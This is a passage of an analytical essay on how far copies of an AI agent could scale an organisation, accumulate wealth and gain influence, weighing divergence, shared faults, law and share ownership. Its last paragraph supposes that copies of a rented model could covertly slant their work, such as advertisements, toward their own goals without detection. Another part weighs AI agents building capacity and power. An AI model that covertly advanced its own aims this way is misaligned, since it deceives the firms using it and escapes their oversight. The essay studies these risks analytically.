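Copies of an agent can have different aims if its goal refers to itself. Suppose an agent wants to increase the balance of its own bank account. If someone copies it and gives the copy a separate account, the two become competitors. If the original instead wants to increase the balance of one particular account, whoever manages it, the copy will help. Shulman noticed that even a selfish emulation has a reason to make its future copies care about each other. If it cares equally about two of them, it does best when they also care equally about each other.

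If the copies did share an outside aim, Williamson's puzzle about mergers would return. Unlike a manager who has sold her business, a copy whose only aim was the common goal would not need a bonus or a promise. A parent organisation could therefore leave it alone and step in only where that helped, and the main explanations of why firms cannot do this would no longer apply.

Training may not produce such agents. Hadfield and Koh compare training to writing a contract that cannot cover every situation, so developers can't be sure what an agent is really pursuing. This is a serious agency cost for the people who use the agents. But if training went wrong in the same way for every copy, the copies would still agree with one another, so the problem would not limit the agents themselves.

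Divergence is more of an obstacle to copies of an AI agent. Suppose a copy takes ten hours to learn a job and its operator resets it every 100 hours to prevent drift. The copy then spends 10% of its time relearning the job, or 50% if the operator resets it every 20 hours. Shulman proposed saving a new version once the learning is done. But that version also keeps any change in aims that happened during the learning, so somebody has to test it again.

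#### Managers and training

The shortage of managers is the limit that copying overcomes most completely. In the example based on Lucas's model, Maria could not profitably take over Tom's 100 workers, but a copy of her could run them and bring in $40,000 a day instead of Tom's $20,000. The firm would gain as long as the extra cost of using the copy instead of Tom was below $20,000 a day, and the same would hold for each business it took over after that.

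But if every firm could rent the same copy, the advantage would go to whoever owned something others couldn't copy, such as computing hardware, land or private data.

Penrose's limit on growth largely disappears too. Every person has to learn from scratch, as Erdil points out in Patel's interview, while an AI can learn once and work everywhere. But an organisation entering a new business would still have no experienced agent to copy.

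An AI agent would also have to build computing capacity. Suppose each dollar of capacity earns 50 cents a year, and the agent spends all its earnings on more capacity. If new capacity starts work the following year, the agent grows by 50% a year. If construction takes three years, it grows by about 30% a year. Like the shortage of managers that Penrose described, slow construction therefore limits how fast the agent grows but not how large it can become.

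#### Shared faults

If one copy fails, another can take its place, so accidents to individual copies would hardly matter, but a fault in the model itself would matter because every copy would share it. Suppose a thousand copies share a flaw that has a 2% chance each year of destroying them all. They would have an even chance of lasting about 34 years, and the odds would be the same for a million copies. Hadfield and Koh warn that copied agents may make the same mistake at the same moment. They mention the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which automated trading probably made worse and which wiped out about $1 trillion in share value within 15 minutes.

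An organisation could protect itself by using different models, but those models would be less likely to have the same goals. Patel's picture of companies that evolve has a similar difficulty, because selection needs variation as well as accurate copying, and perfect copies do not vary.

#### Rivals and the law

Copying does not remove the limits that come from outside the agent. In Shulman's scenario, free copying drives pay down to the cost of hardware, which leaves an ordinary agent with nothing to invest. An agent could keep growing only if it was better than its rivals or owned what they needed. Good organisation wouldn't help it much if every rival was equally well organised.

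Law could stop an agent's growth earlier. AI systems may not receive wages, since they don't need wages to motivate them, and Grace thinks the proceeds of their work could go to their human owners. They may also lack property, votes and people's trust. An agent in that position could accumulate very little, even if it were cleverer than anyone.

Governments could drop these restrictions. Dai suggested that some countries might place all their productive resources under one AGI and outcompete countries that refused. In the discussion that followed, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that military competition would push countries to do this, but doubted that economic competition would, because countries with inefficient economies do not usually disappear. Shah also expected merger law to keep preventing companies from gaining too much power. Dai was less sure, because merger law targets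 mergers that reduce competition, and two monopolies in different industries do not compete.

### Organising and owning

An investor can hold shares in thousands of companies without managing any of them. Van Zandt and Radner point out that companies with the same shareholders are still separate firms, because they make their decisions separately. The limits on what one organisation can direct therefore do not restrict what one person can own. An AI agent that expanded by buying shares would avoid garbled orders, office politics and the need to train managers, even if it could not be copied.

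An AI agent's share of the world's wealth would rise only if its holdings grew faster than everyone else's. It might manage this without special skill, because human investors spend much of what they earn and an agent could reinvest everything. Suppose total wealth grows by 4% a year and the agent starts with a millionth of it. The table shows how long the agent would take to own 1%, and its chance of surviving that long if it has a 2% risk each year of being destroyed or losing everything.

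| Yearly return, all reinvested | Years to reach 1% of all wealth | Chance of surviving that long |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 324 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 64 | 27% |
| 50% | 25 | 60% |

An agent would accumulate wealth very slowly through saving alone. To own a large part of the economy within a few decades, it would need returns far above what ordinary investors earn. Such returns get harder to find as a fortune grows, because large purchases push prices up. Rivals with similar AI would also be looking for the same bargains.

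Owning shares also brings less influence than the size of a fortune suggests. With $10 billion, an agent could buy 1% of companies together worth $1 trillion, or a majority of companies together worth a little under $20 billion. With a 1% stake, it would leave almost every decision to other people. With a majority, it could appoint the directors, but it would then have to judge whether they were doing what it wanted, so it would face agency costs again. To make the companies work together, it would have to combine their information and settle their disputes, as any head office does. The limits on organising restrict what an agent can do with its property more than how much it can own.

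The first obstacle is legal, because an agent needs some way to own shares. Ownership depends on registration and access to courts. Hadfield and Koh recount that in ancient Athens only citizens could legally own land or go to court to enforce a contract. Firms today must register before they can sue, and AI agents have no equivalent system. An agent could ask a person or company to hold property for it, but it might have no legal remedy if they kept the money. Hadfield and Koh discuss making a registered person or company answer for everything an agent does, and giving agents a legal status modelled on that of corporations. The second option would remove much of this obstacle.

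Copies could also gain influence without owning anything, if thousands of firms rented the same model. Grace gives the example of an AI that writes advertisements for no pay, but words them to slightly advance its own goals too. Copies in different firms could do this without belonging to one organisation, and merger law would not apply to them. But the copies would have to favour the same ends without anyone noticing, and each could do only as much as its job allowed. A firm that became suspicious could stop renting the model, whereas it cannot dismiss a shareholder.
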